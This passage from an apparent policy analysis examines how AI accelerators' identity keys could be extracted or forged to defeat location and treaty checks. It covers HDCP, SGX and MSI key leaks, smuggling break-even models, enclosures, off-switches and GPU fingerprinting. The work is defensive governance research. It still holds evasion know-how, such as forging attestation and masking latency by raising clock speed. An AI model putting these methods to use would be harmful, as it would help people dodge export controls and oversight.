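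Outsiders would probably have noticed the formula behind ROCA if Infineon had published its library, but attackers can also read an open design. Under ENISA's rules, developing an attack scores 0 points for using public knowledge and up to 9 for using closely guarded knowledge, so an open chip needs stronger protection to make up the difference. One leak can remove all 9 points from a secret design but none of the points that come from stronger protection. Leaked boot code helped the researchers who broke Nvidia's Tegra X2.

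Eben Upton, who runs Raspberry Pi, conceded in a reply to a reader that publishing weaknesses has drawbacks, and that the best policy may change as the number of vulnerable devices in use grows. He thought the worst policy was to reassure customers about a flaw that attackers already knew about.

A chip with an open design still needs to be tested after it is made. How much a circuit leaks depends on its layout, its power supply and the factory's process, and a reader cannot judge any of these from the published code. The manufacturer also chooses the fuses, which are usually proprietary, as the RP2350's antifuses were.

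### The public record of AI accelerators

Nvidia's H100 has a FIPS 140-3 certificate, number 5446, at Level 2. Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia through the process, announced it in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. Another sec-certs snapshot shows that the GPU had been on NIST's list of products under test, with a date of 22 February 2024. A product's overall level is the lowest it gets in any area, so the H100 must have met at least Level 2 for physical security. But Level 2 focuses on making tampering leave traces, which will not stop an owner who takes the GPU apart in private.

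Nvidia has since submitted a security module for Vera, the CPU it pairs with its Rubin GPUs. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026) lists 16 September 2026 as the start of NIST's review. A product reaches this stage once the laboratory has sent in its report, according to NIST's *IUT List* (2026).

There appears to be no public attack-potential score for a data-centre GPU, and no public independent test of how well one protects its identity key against physical attack. No one is known to have published an extraction of such a key either.

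The lack of a published attack on the H100 is weak evidence that its keys are safe. Nobody had published an attack on the RP2350 after the first month of the challenge either, and the Xbox One went more than twelve years without a public break of its boot ROM. Researchers can destroy a hundred RP2350s at little expense, but a single H100 costs more than the prize that Raspberry Pi paid, and Nvidia's closed firmware would add months of preparation. A copied GPU identity also had few uses until Nvidia made location reports compulsory for some cloud providers in November 2026. A smuggler who has one will keep quiet about it.

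The lack of a published attack is stronger evidence that a chip is secure if researchers would probably have found and published an attack had one existed. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that an affordable attack on the H100 exists. If such an attack would have had a 90% chance of being found and published by now, the lack of a publication should lower the official's estimate to 9%. If the chance was only 10%, which seems closer to the truth for an expensive, closed chip that few researchers have tried to attack, the estimate should fall only to 47%. The public prize that CNAS proposed could raise the chance that an existing attack is found and published, provided that somebody also gave the contestants GPUs to break.

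## How much does one stolen key give the attacker?

If someone finds an affordable way to extract keys from AI chips, the damage will depend on which key they get and what the verifier expects that key to prove.

### One chip's identity key

A smuggler who has one GPU's identity key can use a decoy device to respond in place of that GPU, but not in place of any other. A location server that checks 1,000 particular GPUs requires signatures from 1,000 different keys.

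The same key gives the attacker far more if the verifier checks only that a chip is genuine, and not which chip it is. With the certification key of one Intel server, Chuang and colleagues could sign reports for any computer. *SoK: SGX.Fail*, by van Schaik, Seto and colleagues, describes a similar, earlier attack on PowerDVD, a program for playing ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. Its maker, CyberLink, sends the keys for decrypting discs only to software inside an SGX enclave on a genuine Intel processor. The researchers extracted the attestation key from one older processor, ran CyberLink's software outside SGX, and signed a report that it was inside. CyberLink's server accepted the report and sent the keys, which the researchers used to play a disc on a computer with no SGX support.

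### HDCP and the cost of a shared secret

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between devices such as a Blu-ray player and a television. It also lets each device check that the other has a licence. In the first version, a central authority used a secret master key to compute a private key for every device.

The master key is a 40 × 40 table of numbers, *S*. Each device has a public list *v* of 40 zeros and ones, and a private list *u* = *Sv*. When two devices connect, they exchange public lists. Each multiplies its own private list by the other's public list, entry by entry, and adds the results. If *S* is symmetric, both get the same number, which becomes their shared secret.

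A 2 × 2 table *S* with rows (2, 5) and (5, 3) shows the weakness. Device A has the public list (1, 0) and the private list (2, 5). Device B has the public list (0, 1) and the private list (5, 3). A computes 2 × 0 + 5 × 1 = 5, and B computes 5 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 5, so they agree. A third device, C, has the public list (1, 1). Its private list is (7, 8), the sum of A's and B's private lists. Anyone who has extracted the keys of A and B can therefore work out C's key without touching C.

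*A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* (Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, 2001) described this flaw. In the real system, a desktop computer can calculate the master key in a few seconds from the private keys of a suitable set of 40 devices. A random set of 40 is suitable about 30% of the time, and a random set of 50 almost always contains a suitable 40. An attacker could also buy keys instead of extracting them from devices, because the authority sold manufacturers 10,000 key pairs for $16,000.

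In September 2010, somebody posted the HDCP master key online. Fox News' *HDTV Code Crack Is Real, Intel Confirms* reports that Intel, which developed HDCP, tested the key and found it produced working device keys. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that the leak destroyed both of HDCP's functions, because an eavesdropper could compute two devices' private keys from their public ones and decrypt the video, and an unlicensed manufacturer could make as many valid keys as it liked. HDCP had a revocation list, but Crosby and colleagues had already pointed out that a forger can generate new keys not on it.

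Intel thought few people would use the leaked key, because they would have to make a custom chip, which would take "a lot of work and a lot of expense". A year later, according to The Register (2011), two researchers at Ruhr University in Germany intercepted and decrypted HDCP video with an FPGA board that cost little more than $200.

The authority could not change the master key without cutting off the devices people already owned. The new version, HDCP 2, gives each receiver, such as a television, standard RSA keys and a signed certificate, so extracting many receivers' keys no longer reveals the authority's key. But this protected only new devices, and Cryptography Engineering's *Reposted* (2012) found mistakes in HDCP 2 as well.

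One mistake was in a response-time check like those proposed for GPUs. A television had to answer a challenge within 7 milliseconds to show that it was near the player. HDCP 2 had a second procedure for slow televisions, in which the television computed its answer before the clock started. An attacker could alter the devices' messages so that the player used the slow procedure and the television used the normal one. The attacker could then take as long as necessary to get an answer from a television in China and still give it to a player in New York on time. The attack did not require a stolen key. Version 2.2 corrected the mistake, at least in new devices.

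Van Schaik's group had already obtained an earlier secret from Secret Network, the blockchain whose master key Chuang's group obtained in 2025. They bought one server with a known processor flaw, joined the network and extracted the 32-byte seed that every node held. The seed could decrypt all the network's private transactions since 2020. The operators switched to a new seed but could not make the old transactions secret again. The network still relied on a single shared secret, so Chuang's group also needed only one machine to obtain the master key in 2025.

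### Keys that never enter the chip

Tamper-resistant chips do not protect the private keys that a manufacturer keeps in its offices. In 2023, intruders stole and released data from MSI, which makes gaming laptops and motherboards. Duo's *Intel BootGuard Firmware Signing Keys Found in MSI Data Leak* reports that the security firm Binarly found private keys for signing the firmware of 57 MSI products. Binarly also found Intel Boot Guard keys covering 116 products, though TechPowerUp quotes Binarly's chief executive as saying 166.

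Boot Guard makes a PC check its first firmware before running it. The PC's manufacturer generates a pair of signing keys, keeps the private key, and burns a hash of the public key into each machine. Anyone with MSI's private key can therefore sign malicious firmware that the affected machines will accept as MSI's. MSI can use a new key for new products, but it cannot change the hash in machines it has already sold. Binarly's chief executive, Alex Matrosov, called such keys "very hard to revoke or change".

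After MSI's leak, Binarly learned in March 2025 that a firmware package from Clevo, another laptop maker, apparently contained Boot Guard private keys.

For an AI chip, the nearest equivalent is the key with which the manufacturer signs firmware. If that key leaked and could not be revoked on chips already sold, the chips' owners could run their own firmware on them without a laser or a voltage glitch. Firmware that ran early enough to access the identity key could copy it out at almost no cost per chip.

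A thief with the key that signs device certificates could forge credentials for GPUs that do not exist, as HDCP's forgers could for televisions. Nvidia could recover more easily, provided its root key was still safe. The private keys inside genuine GPUs would still be secret, so Nvidia could revoke the stolen key and issue new certificates for the same GPUs. Verifiers would reject those GPUs until the new certificates arrived.

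| Stolen key | What the thief can do | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One chip's identity key | Impersonate that chip, or any genuine chip if the verifier is not particular | Revoke one certificate |
| Secret shared by a product line | Defeat whatever it protects on every chip | New chips, if the secret is in fuses or ROM |
| Firmware-signing key | Run any firmware on every chip that trusts the key | New chips, if the public key is permanent |
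| Certificate-signing key | Invent chips | New certificates for all genuine chips |

### When is it worth attacking thousands of chips?

Ansari calls it "economically implausible" for even a highly capable attacker to probe or edit thousands of chips one by one, but he gives no figures. An attacker may not need thousands, since in HDCP the keys from 40 devices could be used to work out the keys of all the others. AI chips with unique, unrelated keys don't have this weakness, so a smuggler has to extract 5,000 keys to hide the diversion of 5,000 such GPUs from a location check.

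Let *F* be the cost of developing the attack, *m* the cost of using it on each chip, and *v* the gain per chip. The profit on *N* chips is *N*(*v* − *m*) − *F*. If *v* is greater than *m*, the attack pays when

*N* > *F* / (*v* − *m*).

The gain *v* includes only the value that the copied key adds to a smuggled GPU. Where nobody checks a GPU's location, the key adds nothing, so *v* is zero.

Suppose, using invented figures, that *F* is $5 million, *m* is $2,000 and *v* is $10,000. The smuggler breaks even at 5,000,000 / 8,000 = 625 chips and makes a $35 million profit on 5,000 chips. By comparison, smugglers are estimated to have brought more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

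In this model, attacking more chips makes the attack more profitable, because the smuggler spreads *F* over all of them. Ansari's conclusion holds only if *m* is greater than *v*, so that the smuggler loses money on every chip. That may well be true of the methods he has in mind, microprobing and editing circuits with an ion beam, which take skilled work on each chip and can easily ruin it. It is much less likely to be true of a voltage glitch that an operator can repeat in an hour.

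Damage to the chips can change the answer completely. If each attempt ruins a GPU worth *c* with probability *p*, the average cost per surviving GPU with a copied key is

(*m* + *pc*) / (1 − *p*).

With *c* at $30,000 and a failure rate of 10%, the cost is about $5,600, and the threshold rises to 1,125 chips. At 20%, the cost equals the assumed gain of $10,000, so the smuggler never recovers the development cost. If extraction always destroys the chip, the smuggler has no chips left to smuggle.

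| Case | Development cost | Cost per usable chip | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $5 million | $2,000 | 625 chips |
| 10% of attempts ruin the GPU | $5 million | $5,556 | 1,125 chips |
| 20% of attempts ruin the GPU | $5 million | $10,000 | Never |
| Extraction always destroys the GPU | $5 million | – | Never |
| Cheap method found | $29,000 | $2,000 | 4 chips |
| One secret works for all chips | $5 million | Almost nothing | About 500 chips |

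The cheap method in the table assumes that *F* falls by a factor of 170, as much as TEE.fail reduced the equipment cost of tapping a server's memory. *F* could fall further if researchers publish a complete method or a government lends smugglers its laboratory. The smugglers would then pay little or nothing for development and could profit starting with the first chip.

A shared secret lowers the threshold only slightly, because the first attacker still has to pay to develop the attack. But that attacker can then post the secret online, as someone did with the HDCP secret, and everyone else gets it free.

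Smugglers also need enough workstations and operators to extract the keys. If a workstation can process one GPU per working day, it can process about 250 a year. A large smuggling ring might manage 20 workstations, which could process 5,000 GPUs a year. Processing 450,000 GPUs in two years would take 900 workstations, which would be difficult to staff and even more difficult to hide. Slow extraction could therefore limit the scale of smuggling even if each chip is profitable.

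### How a verifier learns that a key is stolen

A manufacturer can revoke a certificate only once it knows or suspects that someone has stolen the key. It might find out because the thief publishes the key or tries to sell it, or because customs officers seize a GPU that is supposedly still responding from a data centre in Malaysia.

A verifier can detect a copied key by noticing that two devices are using it, but only if the smuggler lets the real GPU answer as well as the decoy. Even then, the verifier cannot tell from the answers which device is the original.

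Where a verifier accepts any genuine chip, the use of one key to vouch for 50 servers at once should raise suspicion, but each customer may see only one of those servers. The customers would have to compare records to notice the reuse. Even that would not have helped with the "unlinkable" mode of Intel's older attestation system for SGX. The system used group signatures, which show that some processor in a group signed a report but not which one, and in this mode even Intel could not tell whether two reports came from the same processor. This protected owners' privacy, but it also let a thief reuse one key without leaving a pattern.

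Van Schaik and colleagues suggest giving each small group of PowerDVD customers its own disc key. If a pirated film appears, a tracing scheme can show which group's key the pirate used, and revoking that key affects only a few honest customers.

Each AI chip has its own identity key, so revoking a stolen key should affect only that chip's owner. That owner may be innocent, because a reseller, a repair shop or a previous owner could have copied the key, and a buyer has no way to check. The key is stored in fuses, so the buyer cannot replace it, and once the key is revoked, the GPU can never again use it to pass attestation. The GPU would still compute as before unless it also needed a licence tied to that identity.

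The manufacturer faces a harder decision when an attack works on every chip of a given model. It doesn't know which keys attackers have stolen, so it must either distrust all of the chips or trust all of them.

### What happened when SGX broke

Mithril Security, a company that blogs about SGX, said in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* that Intel would automatically revoke the affected processors after a complete break, with no action needed from users. But Van Schaik and colleagues found that recovery from earlier breaks was much slower.

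Most of those breaks came from flaws that Intel could correct with new microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor. But on the SGX machines that used group signatures, the processor derived its keys before the operating system started, so a machine needed the new microcode in its BIOS, the firmware that starts a PC, to regain trusted status. Owners had to wait for the motherboard's manufacturer to release a BIOS update.

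The researchers downloaded every BIOS update they could find from six manufacturers and looked for fixes to six SGX flaws. They found about 5,300 cases in which an update fixed one of the flaws on a product for the first time. The typical manufacturer took 52 days after a flaw became public to release fixes for half of its affected products. HP took 25 days and Lenovo 125. These figures understate the delay because they leave out products that never received a fix and the time owners took to install one. Many owners probably never did.

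In August 2022, Intel disclosed a group of flaws that could expose SGX secrets, but two months later its servers still rated affected machines as trusted. If Intel had withdrawn trust immediately, honest owners' machines would have failed attestation while they waited for an update. Intel planned to withdraw it by March 2023. After van Schaik and colleagues reported their findings, Intel moved the date up to November 2022 for some machines and January 2023 for popular servers and desktops. The researchers had taken Secret Network's seed from an affected server that Intel still trusted.

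CyberLink went further and accepted machines that Intel had marked as out of date, so the researchers could get an attestation key with Foreshadow, an attack public since 2018. CyberLink had a commercial reason to be lenient, since people who buy a film player may not know how to update a BIOS.

A physical attack on AI chips could leave the manufacturer with a worse choice, because there may be no update that fixes it. If someone published a cheap way to copy an H100's identity key, Nvidia could either reject signatures from every H100, which would take away a feature that honest cloud companies had paid for, or keep accepting signatures that might be forged. Intel and CyberLink faced a similar decision and both chose continued trust, even though their customers could eventually install a fix.

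### How many keys an attacker needs

A smuggler needs a key for every GPU that a decoy will impersonate, and needs the GPUs to survive the key extraction. The break-even model fits this case best. Raising *m* or the risk of damage can make smuggling unprofitable even if a few keys leak.

A state that wants to falsify a treaty declaration may need many keys or only one, depending on what inspectors check. Suppose it claims that 10,000 GPUs are running approved software, and inspectors demand signed reports from 300 chosen at random. Even if the state has the keys to 99% of the GPUs, the chance that it has the keys to all 300 is only about 5%, so it would need almost every key. But if the inspectors rely on a single machine's signed summary of a training run, that machine's key is enough. A state would not care whether the attack made a profit, and $5 million would be a small price for hiding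 a major violation. It would need no keys to hide GPUs that it never declared.

A thief who wants one model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, may also need very few keys. Suppose a developer stores encrypted weights on a rented server and releases the decryption key only if the server passes attestation. A thief who can forge that attestation receives the key, much as van Schaik's group received the disc keys from CyberLink. The forgery may take two stolen keys, one from a GPU and one from a CPU.

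If the developer accepts any genuine hardware, the thief can buy a few GPUs and destroy them while extracting the keys, which is not an option for a smuggler. If the developer accepts only certain machines, the thief needs the keys of one of those. Either way, the thief has to succeed only once, and revoking the stolen keys afterwards will not recover the weights.

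## What protections would make the assumption safer?

Masking and glitch detectors each make particular attacks harder. Researchers have also proposed larger changes, some to keep an attacker's tools away from the key and others to let a regulator control or recognise a chip without storing a secret worth stealing on it.

### Enclosures that erase the key

An attacker has to get close to the chip to use a laser, a coil or a soldered wire. A tamper-responding enclosure, like the case around a bank's security module, detects a break-in and erases the keys before the intruder can reach them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) counts four products with the highest FIPS 140 rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of any of them. Researchers did extract a key from an older IBM module, but they did it through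 a software flaw, without opening the case.

This record is encouraging but limited, because manufacturers publish little about how the enclosures work. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures on sale, and they find the cost per device hard to estimate.

In one design, a thin conductor winds back and forth through the walls of the case, and a sensor measures the conductor's capacitance or resistance. If a drill cuts the conductor, the reading changes and a circuit erases the keys within milliseconds. Another design sends radio waves around the inside of the case and watches for changes in the signal, though its developers had tested it only with metal probes. Both need a battery to keep the sensors running when the device is unplugged.

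Vincent Immler, one of O'Gara's co-authors, has worked on enclosures that need no battery because the wall acts as a PUF. The wall contains a mesh of conductors whose electrical properties differ slightly from one enclosure to the next. When the power comes on, a circuit measures the mesh and computes the key from those measurements. Drilling through the wall changes the mesh even if the device is unplugged, so the circuit later computes the wrong key.

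Petrie and Aarne note that measuring the mesh can take seconds, which is too slow to stop someone who breaks in while the device is running, so the case would still need active sensors during operation. They also note that the key is exposed in ordinary circuits while the device uses it, though a designer can place those circuits where nobody can reach them without first destroying the mesh.

A case built around an H100 could not erase the GPU's identity key from its fuses, so the case would need its own key, held in volatile memory or derived from the case's own wall. Verifiers would then rely on the case's key instead of Nvidia's, and someone they trust would have to confirm which GPU was inside when the case was sealed.

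For a location check, erasing the key is enough. A smuggler who breaks in gets a working GPU but has no key to give the decoy. A licensing scheme needs a harsher response, because an owner who gets inside could disconnect the licence check and keep using the chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest capacitors that discharge a destructive voltage into the chip, antifuses that permanently disable it, or nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy circuits. With any of these, a false alarm would ruin the owner's GPU.

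### Heat, cables and repairs

Nvidia's B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, all of which must pass through the enclosure. If the enclosure wall runs between the chip and its cold plate, it must be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. If the cold plate is inside the enclosure, something has to carry the heat out. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air pass through metal foam, which leaves no straight path for a probe, or circulating liquid in a closed loop that releases its heat at the wall.

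Data has to get out too. Nvidia's NVL72 rack links 72 GPUs with high-speed NVLink connections. If each GPU had its own enclosure, every link would cross a wall, and an attacker could tap it outside as the TEE.fail team tapped a server's memory. Encryption would prevent this at a price. An H100 exchanges up to 900 GB per second over NVLink, and Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. The chip can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so the cost is

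(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

of its computing power, unless dedicated circuits do the work.

An enclosure around the whole rack would keep those links inside, but then nobody could replace a broken part without opening it. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. At that rate, a rack of 72 GPUs would have roughly ten hardware problems a year, though a restart would fix some of them. To avoid opening the enclosure for the rest, the owner could install spare GPUs and leave the broken ones in place. A larger enclosure also gives an attacker more surface to search for a weak point, and one successful break-in would expose 72 keys.

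### FlexHEG's guarantee processor

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would add a second processor inside the enclosure. This guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could read the data and instructions going in and out. It could count the chip's operations and sign a statement that a model's training had stayed below an agreed amount of computation, without revealing anything else about the model. It could also enforce rules, and accept only rule changes signed by several governments.

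FlexHEG still depends on a secret key. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes an enclosure that erases its signing key if anyone tampers with the enclosure. But the key can be kept in a small, simple processor with a published design, which outsiders can examine far more easily than a GPU. Ansari agrees that one hardened enclosure is easier to defend than circuits spread over a chip, but points out that it is also a single point of failure.

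When many GPUs work together, Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor encrypt its messages with one symmetric key and share that key with every processor that needs to read them. An attacker who broke into one enclosure could therefore forge messages from every processor that had shared its key with the one inside. To address this, they suggest that each processor occasionally sign a summary of its past messages with its own private key.

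The plans for FlexHEG have become more modest. The first memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), required "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without destroying the device. It set a goal of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025 and predicted that the technology would make chip registries, location checks and human inspections unnecessary. Eight months later, Petrie and colleagues wrote that "early versions may need to compromise on security". They thought the first systems might rely heavily on locks, seals, simple sensors and security cameras. Their sketch of an international agreement included a database of chips and physical inspections.

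The later plan is more believable, but its early versions would do little against an owner under suspicion. Locks and cameras keep strangers out of a data centre, but they restrain the owner only if someone else controls the locks and watches the recordings.

### Off-switches that hold no secret

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" through an AI chip. Each would control an essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data.

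1. When the chip powers up, the block has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random 128-bit nonce.
2. The chip's owner sends the nonce to an authoriser, such as a regulator, which signs it with a private key. The signed nonce is the licence.
3. The block checks the signature with the matching public key and, if it is valid, increases the allowance.
4. Every operation uses up one unit. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip, and the chip no longer computes correctly.

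The factory builds the public key into the chip's wiring, so the owner can't simply overwrite it, and the nonce stops them from reusing an old licence. Nothing in the block is secret, so an owner can't get licences by measuring its power use or photographing it with an electron microscope.

The owner can still attack the check itself, so Petrie proposes repeating it in many blocks. To use the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. If someone edits 5,000 blocks with an ion beam, and each edit has a 99.9% chance of leaving the chip intact, the chip has less than a 1% chance of surviving them all. But having many blocks helps only if the attacker has to defeat them separately. If every block has the same design flaw, one trick might work on all of them, so Petrie recommends putting several different designs on each chip.

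The authoriser's private key becomes the most valuable secret in the system, because a thief could use it to sign unlimited licences. The authoriser also can't lock the key away in a vault, because it is in constant use. Petrie calculates that a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would require about 23,000 signatures a second if each block needed two licences a day. He suggests splitting control of the key among several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips.

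Even a perfect off-switch does not show where a chip is. In Petrie's main design, the random nonces do not identify the chip that produced them, so a company with licences for 1,000 GPUs could use those licences on 1,000 smuggled ones. In a variant, each nonce includes a permanent number that identifies the block. The number is not secret, but it ensures that a licence works only on the intended chip, and the authoriser can cut off a GPU that it knows has been diverted. The authoriser must first find out about the diversion, though, and if it relies on response times for that, it again needs a secret identity key.

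Ansari doubts that the blocks can be as small as Petrie says. Petrie starts from a published circuit for elliptic-curve cryptography with fewer than 9,000 logic gates, or about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand such blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari thinks 40,000 is tight once designers add constant-time cryptography, masking and glitch detectors, judging by how much circuitry these defences need in smartcards and payment terminals.

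The objection only partly applies to Petrie's main design. Its blocks check signatures and hold no secrets, so they don't need constant-time code or masking. They do need glitch detectors and repeated checks. If these made each block ten times larger, 10,000 blocks would take up 5% of the chip's transistors, which a manufacturer might refuse to give up, but 1,000 blocks would take up 0.5%.

Ansari's point applies fully to some of the backup designs. In case quantum computers make it possible to forge signatures, Petrie would give some blocks a secret AES key, stored in antifuses and shared with the authoriser. Other blocks would use no cryptography and would each store 10,000 secret bits, and a licence would have to contain the 50 bits that the nonce selects. An owner would gain little by destroying a GPU to read these secrets, since each unlocks only the block it came from. Stealing the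 authoriser's copy of all the secrets would be more useful to an attacker.

### Recognising a GPU without a stored key

Tee and Happel would keep the location check but replace the signature with a fingerprint, a measurement of small physical differences between GPUs. Their program makes the GPU's processing units race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it over many rounds. This order varies from one GPU to another. A number called a seed determines which threads race and how long each waits, so each seed produces a different fingerprint.

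Before a GPU is sold, the verifier would record its fingerprints for many seeds. Later, the verifier would send the GPU one of those seeds, compare the returned fingerprint with the recorded one and measure the response time. Each seed would be used only once.

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud provider. They ran it ten times with each of two seeds on every GPU, making 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the verifier's records and the other two as answers to be checked. The recorded fingerprint closest to each answer came from the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match from a pair of runs raised this to 100% (98.5% to 100%). In a separate test with eight GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

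Picking the right GPU out of 24 is much easier than picking it out of hundreds of thousands, and Tee and Happel expect to need more fingerprints per GPU at that scale. If 1.2% of single-run checks failed, a verifier with 10,000 GPUs would also get 120 false alarms each time it checked them all. Tee and Happel have not established whether fingerprints stay the same as a GPU ages, heats up or travels.

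Tee and Happel also do not know whether an owner could predict a GPU's answers to a fingerprinting program without having the GPU on site. The owner could run the program on the real GPU about 30,000 times a day and use the results to build a model of the GPU. They propose developing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some unpublished, so that an owner who had learned to predict the answers to one could not be sure of passing the next check.

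The program's 2.9-second running time is already a problem, because the 14 milliseconds that revealed the move from Malaysia to China in the earlier example are only 0.5% of it. An owner could hide the shortest possible delay by making the program finish slightly more than 0.5% sooner, for example by raising the GPU's clock speed. Tee and Happel recognise the general danger. Until the program is much faster or its running time is much harder to change, it can identify a GPU but cannot locate it precisely enough to detect the move in this example.

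The verifier's records would also have to be kept secret, because anyone who stole them could program a decoy with the right answers. But they would be on the verifier's own computers, which are much easier to guard than a chip in the suspect's hands. Daily checks for seven years would need about 2,600 seeds, and running each one eight times to make the records would take only about 16 hours per GPU.

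### Registries and inspections

A chip registry gives each advanced chip a unique number and tracks it from the factory until it is destroyed. Ansari considers this feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips more advanced than 14 nm in 2023. There are also comparatively few chips to track. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced.

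A registry records only where a GPU should be, so someone has to check in person that it is there. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible today, but it takes a lot of labour and cannot monitor a site continuously. He also cites Brundage and colleagues, who think the most thorough audits, with short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample chips, are not yet feasible.

An inspector can count GPUs without trusting their keys, but an owner could fill the gaps in a rack with cheaper cards carrying copied serial numbers. To check for this, the inspector could connect a suspicious GPU to a trusted computer, run Tee and Happel's fingerprinting program and compare the result with the registry. The program takes 2.9 seconds, which would not matter when the inspector has the GPU at hand.

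Seals can show whether anyone has opened a server between visits, and most data centres already have cameras. Petrie and Aarne warn that people reportedly defeated some of the seals used in the Cold War. They still expect that an owner would struggle to defeat the seals protecting a large share of a data centre's GPUs without being noticed.

### Chips already sold

Off-switches have to be part of a chip's design, so they can protect only future chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to build a guarantee processor into all leading AI chips. Older chips would then remain relevant to the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Other protections could reach existing chips sooner.

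| Protection | Can it reach chips already sold? | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Off-switches | No | Years to design and make the chips, and longer to replace old ones |
| Guarantee processor built into the chip | No | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| Guarantee processor in a replacement network card | Yes | 2 to 4 years, if it is easy to integrate |
| Seals and other tamper-evident measures | Yes | 1 to 3 years |
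| Fingerprinting | Yes, after a trusted party records the fingerprints | Unknown, since it needs more research |
| Registry | Yes, for chips that owners declare or inspectors find | Near term |
| Physical inspection | Yes, where the owner or government allows it | Available now |

The network card is a promising place for a guarantee processor because data travelling between servers passes through it, and companies other than the GPU's manufacturer can make it. Petrie and Aarne think an independent project costing $10 million to $100 million could produce a working system that combines such a card with a tamper-evident enclosure.

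Adding an enclosure to an old GPU would not protect a key that had already been stolen, so verifiers would have to stop accepting the old key on the day the enclosure was added. Smugglers would not hand over their GPUs for these changes, so GPUs that have already disappeared would remain unmodified unless someone found them.
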